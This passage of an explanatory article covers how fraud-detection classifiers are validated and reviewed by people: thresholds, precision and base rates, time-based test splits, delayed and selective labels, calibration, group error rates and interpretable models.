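# Human review of machine learning fraud-detection models: statistical tests, expert examination and transparency

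## How a fraud model turns a score into an action

A fraud-detection model is a statistical classifier that estimates how likely a payment, an insurance claim, or an application for credit or a public benefit is to be fraudulent. Banks, merchants, insurers and public agencies handle far more cases than their staff could read, so they use these models. The model gives each case a fraud score, and the organisation decides in advance which scores lead to approval, review by a person or refusal. A refusal or freeze that follows from the score without a person's decision is an automated action.

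"Human review" refers to two kinds of work that are easy to confuse. Some reviewers examine the model itself, both before and after it goes into use, and judge whether anyone should rely on its scores. Others decide individual cases that the model has flagged.

The fraud controls of a large, unnamed e-commerce company show how the parts fit together. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) describe them in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning*, with transactions from 26 September to 20 November 2019. The system's numbers date from that period and may not apply to other businesses.

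### What the model takes in and where its labels come from

A fraud-detection system starts with the amount, time, addresses and device recorded in a card order. Much of the useful information lies in how the order compares with past activity, so the system also computes inputs such as the card's average spending, the number of payments on the same day and the places of earlier purchases. The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Credit card fraud detection system*, a chapter of an online textbook, describes how the system combines these inputs with the payment details into a list of values, the feature vector, which the model turns into a score.

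The merchant's model was a random forest, a large set of decision trees that each sort payments by a series of tests on the inputs. Each tree is built from a random part of the data and of the inputs, and the forest combines their results. Random forest was the most widely used supervised learning method in the literature covered by *An Introduction to Machine Learning Methods for Fraud Detection* (2025), a review of more than 120 publications. Supervised learning models learn from past cases already labelled "fraudulent" or "legitimate".

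In online retail, many of those labels come from disputes, in which the owner of a stolen card contests a charge and gets the money back. Others come from investigation. According to the Fraud Detection Handbook, staff at a card issuer phone the cardholder about a suspicious payment and record the answer. They usually check the card's other recent payments too, so one confirmed fraud can yield several labels. Merchants who use the payment processor Stripe can refund a payment and mark it as fraudulent, and Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention* lists these reports among the data its models learn from. Experts can also label cases after the event, but this is slow. For one bank dataset in the 2025 review, the researchers started with over 427,000 raw records and kept 48,559 cases, from a period for which domain experts had verified every label.

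None of these sources is fully reliable. A dispute may arrive long after the payment, or never, if the cardholder does not notice. It may also be false. In the Merchant Risk Council's *2026 Global eCommerce Payments & Fraud Report* (2026), a survey of merchants, at least a third reported first-party misuse, in which customers dispute purchases they made themselves. A label based only on the dispute does not distinguish these customers from victims of theft. A payment that the system refused produces no dispute, so whether it was fraudulent usually stays unknown (the problem of selective labels).

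### Thresholds and the review band

A threshold is a score at which the treatment of a case changes. The merchant had two, 500 and 617, on a scale from 0 to 1000. The system automatically approved payments with scores under 500, which made up 82.1% of the total, and automatically refused those with scores above 617, which made up 3.2%. A fraud analyst decided the remaining 14.7%, which fell in the review band between the two thresholds.

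The merchant also used its own rules of thumb to send some payments to review even though their scores lay outside the band. These payments made up 6.2% of the transactions in the researchers' data. Fraud-detection systems commonly combine such rules with a model. According to the Fraud Detection Handbook, a card issuer's system applies hand-written blocking rules before the model scores a transaction.

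The analyst at the merchant saw the fraud score together with the billing and shipping addresses, the items in the order, the browser and device, the location of the internet connection, and the history of the card or account. The analyst could approve the payment, refuse it, or escalate it to a senior analyst for a slower and fuller check. The senior analyst would do further research or contact the customer to ask whether the purchase was theirs. Amarasinghe and colleagues put the time for this check at ten minutes a case. After talking to the analysts, they assumed that the senior analyst then decides correctly, but they did not measure whether this was true.

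*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Belém and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study of the same merchant, describes the review band as the payments about which the model is least certain. The fraud rate in the band, about 15%, partly supports this description. Refusing all of these payments would have turned away more than five honest buyers for each fraudster, while approving them all would have let every fraud in the band through.

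Readers can easily mistake a score for a probability. The 15% share of fraud among payments scored between 500 and 617 out of 1000 was less than a third of the 50% to 62% that a reader might infer from those scores. The merchant's scores ranked payments by suspicion, which is enough for setting a threshold, but an analyst who took 600 to mean "60% likely" would probably have been far too suspicious.

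Systems differ in whether a person decides before or after the money moves. At the merchant, the payment waited for the analyst. Stripe scores payments from 0 to 99 and by default blocks those at 75 or above. It allows those from 65 to 74, which merchants on a suitable plan can check in a review queue, but Stripe's sample record of such a payment shows that the card network has already approved it. A reviewer who finds fraud there has to refund the payment instead of stopping it. Card issuers also often investigate after the money has moved, because a model scores a payment in less than a second while an investigation can take days or weeks, according to the Fraud Detection Handbook's *Introduction*. In that case, the system automatically blocks the card to prevent further fraud.

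Machine learning can also set the threshold, instead of a manager choosing a fixed number. Stripe's *Fraud prevention rules* marks the old rule that blocks every payment at the highest risk level as deprecated, and Stripe's *Risk setting and risk controls* recommends that merchants choose a general risk setting and leave the exact thresholds to machine learning. Anyone reviewing such a system has to examine how it sets its thresholds as well as how it computes its scores.

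### Counting the errors

Once a threshold is set, every case falls into one of four groups, depending on whether the system flagged it and whether it was fraudulent. The confusion matrix is a table showing the number of cases in each group. The invented example below covers 10,000 payments, of which 100 are fraudulent.

| | Fraudulent | Legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 (true positives) | 198 (false positives) | 278 |
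| Not flagged | 20 (false negatives) | 9,702 (true negatives) | 9,722 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Four measures follow from it:

- The base rate is the share of all cases that are fraudulent: 100 of 10,000, or 1%.
- Precision is the share of flagged cases that are fraudulent: 80 of 278, or 29%.
- Recall, also called the true positive rate, is the share of fraudulent cases that the system flags: 80 of 100, or 80%.
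- The false positive rate is the share of legitimate cases that the system flags: 198 of 9,900, or 2%.

Precision and the false positive rate both depend on how many honest customers are flagged, and people often confuse them. Here the system flags only 2% of honest customers, but 71% of the people it flags are honest, because honest customers outnumber fraudsters by 99 to 1.

Accuracy, the share of all cases that the system gets right, is of little use when fraud is rare. The system in the illustration is 97.8% accurate, but one that flagged nothing would be 99% accurate. *The accuracy versus interpretability trade-off in fraud detection model* (Nesvijevskaia, Ouillade and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar example in which 3% of transactions are fraudulent, so a model that calls every transaction legitimate is 97% accurate and catches no fraud.

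The base rate matters so much because precision depends on it directly:

precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

Suppose that recall stays at 80% and the false positive rate at 2%, and only the base rate changes. The public dataset that researchers use most for card fraud has 492 frauds in 284,807 payments, or 0.17%, and at that rate precision falls from 29% to about 6%. Cyprus Mail's *Card fraud drives surge in Cyprus payment scams* (2026) gives central bank figures for the first half of 2025, in which fraud made up 0.018% of card payments without strong customer authentication (an extra proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone). At that rate precision would be 0.7%, or about 140 flagged payments for each fraud. Precision falls because fraud is rarer, even though the model tells the two kinds of payment apart as well as before.

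Published base rates measure different things. In the Merchant Risk Council's survey, merchants estimated that 3.5% of the orders they accepted turned out to be fraudulent, about 200 times the Cypriot figure. The European Banking Authority's *Joint EBA-ECB report on payment fraud* (2025) puts fraud at around 0.002% of the total value of payments in the European Economic Area in 2024. The formula above requires a rate by number rather than value, for the same kind of cases that the model will score.

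A confusion matrix also describes a model at only one threshold. At the merchant, "flagged" could mean a score of 500 or more, where a person or the system stops the payment, or a score above 617, where the system refuses it. These definitions produce different matrices for the same model. Raising the threshold flags fewer honest customers but lets more fraud through, so where to set it depends on how much each kind of error costs.

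Amarasinghe and colleagues estimated what each kind of mistake costs the merchant. They set the cost of a missed fraud at three times the value of the payment, because the merchant loses the goods, pays a surcharge to the card processor and may attract more fraudsters. For refusing an honest customer, they assumed a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing future purchases worth three times the payment, which gives an expected cost of 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8 times the payment. If p is the probability that a payment is fraudulent, refusing it has the lower expected cost when 3p is greater than 0.8(1 − p), or when p is above about 21%.

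The review band's 15% is below that, so without analysts, and with payments of equal value, the merchant would have done better to approve the whole band than to refuse it. Analysts are worth employing only if they can separate the frauds from the rest. The weights are rough (the 50% is a guess, because it could not be determined from the data), and they count only the merchant's losses. A refused shopper can try another card, but the harm from a false positive would be very different for someone whose benefit stops.

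The counts are less reliable than they look in a table. "Legitimate" in the records usually means that nobody has shown the case to be fraud, so Nesvijevskaia and colleagues place less confidence in the true negatives and false positives than in the true positives and false negatives.

### Reviewing the model and reviewing a case

Two kinds of people examine the model. An application expert, who knows the fraud from experience such as years of investigating stolen cards or staged accidents, checks whether the model's inputs, reasons and mistakes make sense. A validator, who is independent of the developers, judges whether the model is fit for its use. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other American bank regulators, calls for "effective challenge": critical analysis by objective experts with enough knowledge to find faults, independence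 to report them and standing to get them corrected. The guidance is not binding and mainly concerns banks with more than $30 billion in assets, so it doesn't cover a merchant like the one above. It also excludes simple fixed rules, even though such rules helped decide which of the merchant's payments a person would see.

The fraud analyst and the senior analyst take one to ten minutes to decide whether a particular order is fraudulent. They can't judge the model because they see so little of what it does. If the merchant's model gave scores above 617 to honest customers who send gifts abroad, the system would refuse their payments, and no analyst would learn of it unless one of the merchant's own rules happened to send a payment to review. Analysts would be just as unlikely to see a new type of fraud that scored 300, which the system would approve. Validating the model doesn't settle individual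 cases either. A validator may rightly approve a model with a precision of 29%, but about seven in ten of the people it flags will be honest, so somebody still has to review their cases one by one.

In practice the roles overlap. Analysts' verdicts become labels for the next version of the model, and the Fraud Detection Handbook describes the same staff at card issuers checking alerts and writing the rules that raise some of them. That experience makes them well suited to be application experts, but poor validators of anything they helped to build.

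An organisation that used only one of these checks would most likely choose the statistical one, which is cheap and covers every case on record. But statistical tests assume the labels are correct, so when the model misses a fraud that nobody discovered, the miss counts as a correct decision. Examining the model's reasons can reveal such faults. For a random forest, those reasons generally come from a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the score. It is often a feature attribution, which gives each input a share of the score. Post-hoc explanations can mislead. Amarasinghe and colleagues cite work by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which explanations led people to trust a biased model. Experts who know the fraud may notice faults in both the statistics and the explanations, but they can read only a few cases. If a fault affects one payment in 1,000, an expert who reads 300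 payments drawn at random has a 74% chance of never seeing it.

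## Testing the model statistically

Developers test a fraud model by running it on past cases with known outcomes and counting its errors. Choosing the cases is the hard part, because careless use of an organisation's records can make a poor model look excellent. A validator should therefore find out where the test cases came from before reading the test results.

### Splitting the data by time

Developers divide past cases into a training set, from which the model learns, a validation set, on which they choose settings and thresholds, and a test set, which they leave alone until the end. Drawing these sets at random, as developers do in many fields, is a mistake for fraud because it lets the model learn from cases that came after the ones it is tested on. If some of June's payments are in the training set and some of May's are in the test set, the model can learn a new type of fraud from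 the June cases and then detect it in the May ones. In use, it can learn only from past cases. *KONTOGRAPH* (2026), a paper on detecting money laundering in simulated payments, rejects random splitting for any data with a time order.

Splitting the data by time means training the model on earlier cases and testing it on later ones. Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues (2022), in *Prisoners of Their Own Devices*, used more than 500,000 online applications for accounts at a large retail bank, made over eight months. They trained on the first six months and tested on the last two. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, trained a model on days 0 to 41 of a public e-commerce dataset, chose thresholds on days 42 to 69 and tested on days 70 to 181.

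A model's performance can fall sharply from one period to the next. In *Leakage Safe Graph Features for Interpretable Fraud Detection in Temporal Transaction Networks* (2026), a random forest had an average precision (its precision averaged over all levels of recall) of 0.925 on the validation set and 0.537 on later transactions. Some of that fall probably came from fraud becoming rarer, which lowers precision even if the model works equally well. But the model also ranked the later transactions less accurately. The chance that it scored a random fraud above a random legitimate transaction, which does not depend on how common fraud is, fell from 0.977 to 0.853.

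Splitting the data by time does not prevent leakage, where an input contains information that nobody had when the payment took place. *bioLeak* (2026), a paper on software for finding leakage in medical and other data, describes two forms. The obvious one is an input that records a later event, such as a field showing that the bank has blocked the card. The subtler one arises when developers compute an input from the whole dataset, for example a card's average spending over a year that includes the months after the payment. A model with leakage typically does very well in tests and then fails in use, and nobody notices at first. A validator can look for leakage by deleting every record later than a given payment and recomputing that payment's inputs, which should not change. *KONTOGRAPH* describes an automated check of this kind, which found defects that had survived review. Application experts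 can often find leaking inputs by reading the list of inputs, since they know when each piece of information reaches the organisation.

Even a clean test on later data covers only the changes in fraud that had happened by then. Pombal and colleagues simulated fraudsters adapting afterwards. They added two artificial inputs that made fraud easier to detect in one group of customers during training, made those inputs useless in the test period, and compared 50 models. The models that looked best before the change were no longer the best after it, because they had relied so heavily on the two added inputs that they failed to learn some of the useful patterns in the others.

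### Waiting for the labels

The newest cases are the most relevant for testing a model, but their labels are the least reliable. Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection*, measured how long it took to block cards after fraud in a working system. Only 1% of the cards used fraudulently were blocked within an hour of the first fraudulent payment, and 30% within a day. Most of the others took up to a week or ten days to block, and some cardholders reported a fraud only weeks later. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) calls the time between a decision and its label the "blind period", and says that confirming a problem can take six months or longer after it is first suspected.

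According to Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, card issuers deal with the delay by treating a payment as genuine if nobody disputes it within a set period, such as a month. Investigators' verdicts arrive much sooner but cover only the cards that the system has flagged.

This mixture of fast and slow labels can make a model look better or worse than it is. Suppose a day's payments include 1,000 frauds, the model flags 800 of them, and 300 of the 1,000 have labels by the next morning. If those 300 are a random selection, about 240 of them will be among the flagged payments, and estimated recall will be about 80%, which is correct. Precision will look far too low, because the other 560 frauds the model caught still count as legitimate. But if the 300 have labels because investigators worked through the model's alerts, all of them will be among the flagged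 payments, and recall will appear to be 100%.

*A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) draws the same distinction in general terms. An estimate from the labelled cases is merely out of date if neither the delay nor the choice of cases to label depends on the model or the true outcome. Otherwise, it is biased. In fraud detection, both the delay and the choice usually depend on the model or the outcome, because investigators check the cases the model flags.

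Recent cases are best left out of the test set until their labels have matured. An organisation can work out how long that takes from older cases, for instance by finding how many days after payment it took for 95% of eventual customer fraud reports to arrive. If labels take 30 days to mature, a model that goes into use on 1 July can have been trained only on payments made up to about 1 June, so a fair test leaves a 30-day gap between the training and test periods.

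Waiting for labels is a disadvantage because the evidence is older when it arrives. Deng's procedure permits automatic approval or refusal only where randomly checked cases show an error rate below a set limit. In a dataset of blockchain transactions, with 20% of cases checked, the procedure automated 75.3% of decisions when labels were immediate and 42.4% when they arrived seven time periods late. The checks were simulated and the paper is a single-author preprint, so the direction of the effect deserves more weight than its size.

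Some frauds never come to light, however long the organisation waits. *Fraud Detection via Bayesian Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Gaussian Processes and Multilayer Networks* (2026) therefore treats every case without a confirmed fraud as unlabelled instead of legitimate. Its model assumes that each fraud has the same chance η of going unrecorded. Under that assumption, a test measures recall correctly, because the same share of caught and missed frauds goes unrecorded, but measured precision equals the true precision multiplied by (1 − η). If η is 20%, a true precision of 50% would appear as 40%.

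The assumption is convenient but doubtful when a model's flags determine which cases people investigate. Suppose a model flags 80 of 100 frauds and investigators confirm them all, but only 10 of the 20 it missed are reported. Recall will appear to be 80 out of 90, or 89%, when it is really 80%. Random checks of payments below the threshold can find some of the ten unreported frauds.

### Refused payments and selective labels

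The true outcome of a refused payment usually stays unknown. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) describes this problem in many fields where past decisions hide some outcomes, including the release of defendants before trial.

Missing outcomes can leave the most important results almost completely uncertain. Suppose a merchant refuses 5,000 of 1,000,000 payments and later learns of 800 frauds among those it approved. If 4,000 of the refused payments were fraudulent, the refusals had a precision of 80% and a recall of 83%. If only 1,000 were, precision was 20% and recall 56%. The merchant's records would be identical in both cases. Deng proves more generally that, without some assumption about the unseen outcomes, the same records are consistent with every automated decision being right and with every one being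 wrong. The proof concerns delayed outcomes, but the argument also applies to outcomes that never arrive.

The usual approach is to estimate the missing outcomes from similar cases that the organisation let through, which lenders call reject inference. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) develops methods of this type, starting from the finding that a model's average error and many of the differences between groups cannot be determined without further assumptions.

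*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) sets out two assumptions that would be enough. The recorded information must account for which cases people let through, and every kind of case must have had some chance of getting through. Fraud systems tend to violate both assumptions. An analyst who phones a customer learns something that may not be recorded in the data. If the system refuses every payment scoring above 617, as at the merchant described earlier, there are no approved payments above that score to learn from. A statistical model can still produce estimates for payments above 617, but only by extrapolating from lower scores.

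Some organisations avoid the difficulty by counting every refusal as a fraud. Pombal and colleagues tested the effect of this on their bank data. They trained a model on three months of applications, set its threshold on the next month and tested it on the month after that. They did this four times, moving forward one month each time. From the second round on, they labelled as fraud every application in the training and validation data that an earlier model had flagged, even if it was honest. In every round, they set the threshold so that the false positive rate appeared to be 5%.

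Measured against the true labels, the false positive rate for older applicants rose from 8% in the first round to 30% in the last. The paper also reports a threefold rise for the younger group but gives 15% for both rounds, which looks like a misprint. A bank using this model would believe it was turning away 5% of honest applicants when it was turning away 30% of the older ones. Each honest applicant labelled as a fraud probably makes the next model more likely to flag similar people. This result comes from one dataset and a crude labelling practice, although the researchers describe the practice as common. The only direct way to learn how refused applications would have turned out is to accept a random share of them, which requires a decision about the live system.

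### The same customer on both sides of the split

Thieves tend to use a stolen card repeatedly in a short time. Nguyen and colleagues found that more than 90% of cards with a fraudulent payment had another payment within a day of the first fraudulent one. If ten payments from one stolen card are in the training set and ten are in the test set, a model can score well on the second ten by recognising the delivery address, even though it may have learned nothing that would help it detect fraud by other thieves.

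Splitting by time removes most of this overlap, but a series of frauds can still run across the dividing date, and some customers can still appear in both periods. *An Introduction to Machine Learning Methods for Fraud Detection* presents two case studies with real bank data. In the first, the researchers used a stricter approach, splitting the transactions by time and also keeping all of a customer's transactions in the same set.

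A test that excludes every customer in the training data measures performance only on new customers, whereas a bank's model will mostly score existing ones. It seems better to report two results, one for all later payments and one for those involving only cards, accounts and devices that do not appear in the training data. A large difference between the two suggests that the model has memorised known cases.

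Exact copies of a record should always be removed. Near-copies require a judgement about how similar two records must be to count as the same. For example, two accounts with the same address may belong to one fraudster or to a married couple.

### Measuring at the true base rate

Developers often add extra fraud to the training data because a model learns little from only a few examples of fraud. This doesn't distort the test results as long as the test set keeps the real proportion of fraud. The illustration below shows the same invented model, with a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 1%, on 1,000,000 payments at a base rate of 0.2% and on a test set rebalanced to half fraud.

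| | True base rate | Rebalanced test set |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent payments | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Legitimate payments | 998,000 | 2,000 |
| Frauds caught | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| False alarms | 9,980 | 20 |
| Precision | 13.8% | 98.8% |
| Accuracy | 99.0% | 89.5% |

A manager who saw only the rebalanced result would expect about one false alarm in every 80 alerts, but in use there would be about six false alarms for each fraud caught. If the developers drew the legitimate payments in the rebalanced set at random, the result is easy to correct. Each of the 2,000 legitimate payments in the set represents 499 in actual use, so the 20 false alarms represent 9,980.

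Published precision figures need to be adjusted for the fraud rate before anyone applies them elsewhere. The second case study in *An Introduction to Machine Learning Methods for Fraud Detection* used 23,310 bank transfers, of which 3.4% were fraudulent. The model flagged 285 of the 791 frauds and 32 of the 22,519 legitimate transfers, so its precision was 90%. If only 0.1% of transfers were fraudulent, the same recall and false positive rate would give a precision of about 20%.

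Accuracy is no better a guide, since a system that approved every payment would score 99.8%. In the 2025 review's first case study, a random forest classified 98.4% of 5,000 test payments correctly but missed 78 of the 119 frauds.

The area under the ROC curve is also misleading, though less obviously, because it does not depend on the base rate. An ROC curve plots recall against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. The area under it is 1 for a perfect model and 0.5 for one that scores at random, and it equals the chance that a randomly chosen fraud gets a higher score than a randomly chosen legitimate case. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) illustrates the problem with two sets of 20 cases, one with ten positives and the other with five. The classifier has a recall of 60% and a false positive rate of 40% in both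 sets, so the two results share a point on the ROC plot, but its precision is 60% in the first set and 33% in the second.

The area also gives most of its weight to thresholds that nobody would use. At a false positive rate of 5%, the model would flag 49,900 legitimate payments and at most 2,000 frauds in the illustrative million, yet 95% of the plot's width covers even higher false positive rates. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues object that such measures don't account for how few alerts investigators can check in a day. They recommend counting the fraudulent payments or cards that a model finds among as many alerts as staff can check. By that standard, the random forest that missed two-thirds of the frauds looks more useful, because about 24 of its 25 highest-scoring payments were fraudulent.

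A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall at every threshold, so it shows false alarms in proportion to the frauds caught. A model that scores at random has a precision equal to the base rate at every threshold. An area of 0.6 under the curve is therefore very good when 0.2% of payments are fraudulent and barely better than chance when half are. This makes the area unsuitable for comparing models tested on data with different base rates. Saito and Rehmsmeier point out that, for a single dataset, each point on an ROC curve corresponds to one on the precision-recall curve. The ROC curve is therefore accurate but easy to misread. Because it does not depend on the base rate, it helps reviewers distinguish a worse model from a month with less fraud.

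None of these measures includes the amount of each payment. A value-weighted measure for approved payments divides the value of the fraudulent ones by the value of all of them. Deng found that this share was 3.17 times the fraudulent share by number in a dataset of European card payments, but 0.043 times in a dataset of blockchain transactions. A limit on the number of frauds would therefore have understated the losses in the card data and greatly overstated them in the blockchain data.

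Nesvijevskaia and colleagues observe that a thief can exhaust a card's limit with many small purchases, so the amount of a payment is only a rough guide to the harm. A few large payments can also dominate the total, which makes a value-weighted result less certain than a count. Amarasinghe and colleagues used another value-weighted measure, percent dollar regret, to judge analysts' decisions.

### Intervals and fraud rings

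The random forest caught 41 of the 119 frauds, which gives an estimated recall of 34%, with a 95% confidence interval (Wilson's method) of 27% to 43%. Its estimated precision, based on 44 flagged payments, is 93%, with an interval of 82% to 98%. A large test set does little to narrow the interval for recall if few of its cases are fraudulent, because only the frauds count towards recall.

Having too few legitimate payments also makes estimates imprecise. In the rebalanced illustration above, the false positive rate is based on 20 false alarms among 2,000 payments, and its interval runs from about 0.65% to 1.5%. At the true base rate, even this seemingly narrow interval corresponds to a precision anywhere between 9% and 20%. Keeping all 998,000 legitimate payments would narrow the precision range to between 13% and 14.5%.

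Finding no errors also proves less than people expect. To be 95% confident that the fraud rate among approved payments is below α, a validator who finds no fraud at all in a random sample needs a sample of at least

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − α)

which is 149 payments for a limit of 2% and 2,995 for a limit of 0.1%. Deng uses the same formula with a stricter confidence level, because a validator who tries many thresholds on the same sample will probably find one that passes by luck.

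These calculations treat each payment as a separate piece of evidence, which is wrong for organised fraud. Thousands of payments from one fraud ring may come from the same script, the same few devices and the same list of stolen cards. A model that catches one will probably catch nearly all of them, so these catches are evidence of little more than the model's ability to detect that ring.

Suppose 1,000 of the 2,000 frauds in the illustration came from a single ring, and the model caught all of these and 600 of the others. Its recall is 80%, with an apparent interval from 78% to 82%. If the ring is arrested next month, recall drops to 60%.

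Statisticians allow for this by working out how many independent cases the data are worth. If each ring makes m payments, n payments are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where ρ measures how strongly the payments of a ring share the same fate. It is 0 if the model's success on one payment has no bearing on the others, and 1 if the model always catches or misses them together. With 100 rings of 20 payments each and ρ at 0.5, the 2,000 frauds are worth about 190 independent ones, and the interval for recall widens to between 74% and 86%. In practice, analysts usually find the interval by resampling. They draw whole rings at random, with replacement, recalculate recall, and repeat this thousands of times to see how much it varies. With only two or three large rings even this is unreliable, and it is more honest to report the result for each ring.

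Scoring by card gives a similar correction when nobody knows which frauds belong together. Nguyen and colleagues also scored models on finding the first fraud on each card, which matters most for preventing loss. Their random forest's area under the precision-recall curve was 0.219 over all payments and 0.110 on this harder task. Some of the difference may arise because first frauds are rarer than frauds overall.

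### Calibration

A fraud score is calibrated if it can be read as a probability, so that about 10% of payments with a score of 10% turn out to be fraudulent. The merchant's scores described earlier were not calibrated. Calibration matters when an organisation sets thresholds by cost or shows the score to analysts.

To check whether a model's scores match actual fraud rates, a validator groups the test cases by score and plots the average score in each group against the share of fraud, which gives a reliability plot. The Brier score summarizes the comparison as the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, with fraud as 1 and legitimate as 0. It should be compared with a baseline, because a model that gives every payment a score of 0.2% when 0.2% are fraudulent has a Brier score of 0.002, which looks almost perfect.

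Training on rebalanced data is a common cause of poor calibration. If the only difference between training and use is the base rate, reviewers can correct a score by converting it to odds, multiplying by the true odds of fraud and dividing by the odds in the training data. For a model trained on half fraud and used where 0.2% of payments are fraudulent, a score of 99% means odds of 99 to 1. Multiplying these by 0.002/0.998 gives odds of about 0.2 to 1, or a probability of about 17%.

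When the relation between scores and fraud is less regular, developers can fit it from data. *An Introduction to Machine Learning Methods for Fraud Detection* used isotonic regression, which replaces each score with the fraud rate observed around it and never gives a higher score a lower probability. It then chose the threshold with the lowest expected cost. In its example, a missed fraud costs 50 times as much as a false alarm, so flagging a case lowers the expected cost whenever the probability of fraud is above 1/51, or about 2%. The 34% recall in its first case study comes from the model's default threshold, so a cost-based threshold would probably have caught more frauds but raised more false alarms.

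Most payments have scores near zero, so they dominate any overall measure of calibration and can hide poor calibration at the scores that affect decisions. The validator should therefore check calibration separately in the review band and around each threshold. This may not be possible above the refusal threshold, because refused payments have no reliable labels.

### Comparing the model with the one in use

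A new model should replace the current one only if it performs better. Both should score the same test cases, with thresholds set to produce the same number of alerts. Otherwise, the comparison will mostly show which model flags more cases.

McNemar's test is a simple way to tell whether a difference in recall could be luck. It ignores the frauds that both models catch and those that both miss, since neither kind favours either model. Suppose, as an illustration, that the new model catches 60 frauds that the old one misses, and the old one catches 40 that the new one misses. If the models were equally good, each of these 100 frauds would be as likely to fall on one side as the other. The test statistic is

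(60 − 40)² / (60 + 40) = 4.0

and the probability of a difference at least this large by chance is about 0.046. That is just under the conventional limit of 0.05, but the statistic relies on an approximation. An exact calculation gives 0.057, on the other side of the limit, so the evidence for the new model is weak.

The evidence is weaker still if the frauds are related. If 21 of the 60 came from one fraud ring and count as a single success, the score is 40 to 40. The test also covers only fraudulent cases, so the validator should repeat it on the legitimate payments to see which model raises more false alarms.

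Selective labels can also bias the comparison, in a direction that depends on how the organisation treats payments the old model refused. Leaving them out removes every fraud that the old model stopped but keeps those it let through, which makes the old model look worse than it is. Counting them all as frauds treats every refusal as correct, which favours the old model. A similar problem arises when the old model sends alerts to investigators instead of refusing payments. Nobody investigated the payments that only the new model would flag, so a fraud among them counts as a false alarm unless the victim complained.

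### Comparing error rates between groups

An acceptable overall error rate can hide a much higher one for some customers. Pombal and colleagues compared false positive rates across groups. They reasoned that being flagged is a penalty, and that an honest person's chance of being flagged should not depend on their group. Recall by group is also worth checking, because low recall leaves a group's members less protected against identity theft.

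Error rates can differ between groups even if no group commits more fraud. People who open accounts in false names tend to pose as older customers, who get larger credit limits, and they use fake email addresses. An input that measures how fake an address looks will therefore separate fraudulent from honest applications better among people who give a high age, which can make error rates differ between age groups.

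False positive rates are hard to compare between groups when one group is small. If the model flags 6 of 300 honest customers in a group, the false positive rate is 2%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.9% to 4.3%. If the rate for everybody else is 1%, the test can't distinguish between an equal rate and one four times as high. Collecting more months of data for the small group is better than reporting that the test found no difference.

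Groups with equal false positive rates can still differ in precision. Suppose that recall is 80% and the false positive rate is 1% in two groups, but the base rate of fraud is 0.2% in the first and 0.05% in the second. Precision will be 13.8% in the first group and 3.8% in the second, so a flagged member of the second group is more likely to be honest. An analyst who treats all alerts alike would be too suspicious of that group.

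Any errors in the labels also affect the comparison. In the experiment that counted refusals as frauds, Pombal and colleagues also tried giving each group its own threshold, chosen to equalise the false positive rates on the validation data. Those data contained the false labels, and the gap between the groups, measured against the true labels, still tended to widen from round to round. Dropping the oldest training data, which many organisations do to save storage and computing time, seemed to bring the believed and actual false positive rates closer together but widened the gap between the groups.

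## Making the model's reasons visible

A statistical test can show that a model wrongly flags 30% of older applicants, but not which inputs cause the errors. To identify those inputs, a reviewer has to see how the model reaches its scores. Some models are simple enough to read in full, while others need a post-hoc explanation. Some vendors supply only a score and a few standard phrases.

### Models that a reviewer can read

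A scorecard, which adds or subtracts fixed points for each fact about a case, is the most transparent kind of model. For example, a scorecard might add 20 points for a new device and 10 for an amount over €500, and subtract 25 for an account more than two years old. A €600 payment from a new device on a three-year-old account would score 20 + 10 − 25 = 5. A reviewer can question every line and recompute any score by hand.

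Scorecards are crude, however. This one treats €501 very differently from €499, and it can't make a new device count for more when the amount is high unless somebody adds a line for the combination. Developers may never notice that they need one. Krishnamoorthy (2026) points out in *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* that simple models often start from inputs that each predict the outcome on their own, which discards pairs of inputs that are informative only together.

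A generalised additive model replaces the fixed points with curves:

log-odds of fraud = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

Here β₀ is a starting value and each f is a curve showing what one input contributes at each of its values. The log-odds is the logarithm of the odds of fraud. Suppose β₀ is −6, a fraud probability of 0.25%. If a new device adds 1.5 and a high amount adds 1, the total is −3.5, a probability of 2.9%.

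*InterpretML* (2019) describes a widely used model of this type, the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM). The EBM builds each curve from many small decision trees that use only one input. It takes the inputs in turn, in steps small enough that the order of the inputs doesn't matter. It can also include terms for pairs of inputs, which a reviewer reads as heat maps.

The curves cover every case the model could score, including kinds that no reviewer samples. If the curve for account age falls steadily and then jumps at exactly 365 days, an application expert will want to know what happens to accounts after a year. Curves are harder to interpret when two inputs usually rise and fall together, because the model may attribute their shared effect to either one.

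A model can also be readable in principle but too large to read. Krishnamoorthy counted the parts a reviewer would have to inspect in models of 24 real datasets. The EBMs averaged 2,278 table entries, more than the 1,674 leaves (end points) in the trees of XGBoost, which few people would call readable. The comparison is a little unfair to the EBM, since a reader can take in hundreds of entries at once as a curve, while the effect of one input in XGBoost is spread over many trees. *BAM* (2026) addresses the problem by restricting each pair of inputs to one simple shape, which makes the model somewhat less accurate.

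### What openness costs in accuracy

*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) argued that readable models are not generally less accurate than others, and that most methods perform about equally well on tabular data, such as payment records. That same year, Nesvijevskaia and colleagues warned that readable models may not be accurate enough for fraud detection, where the financial stakes are high. The evidence since then is mixed.

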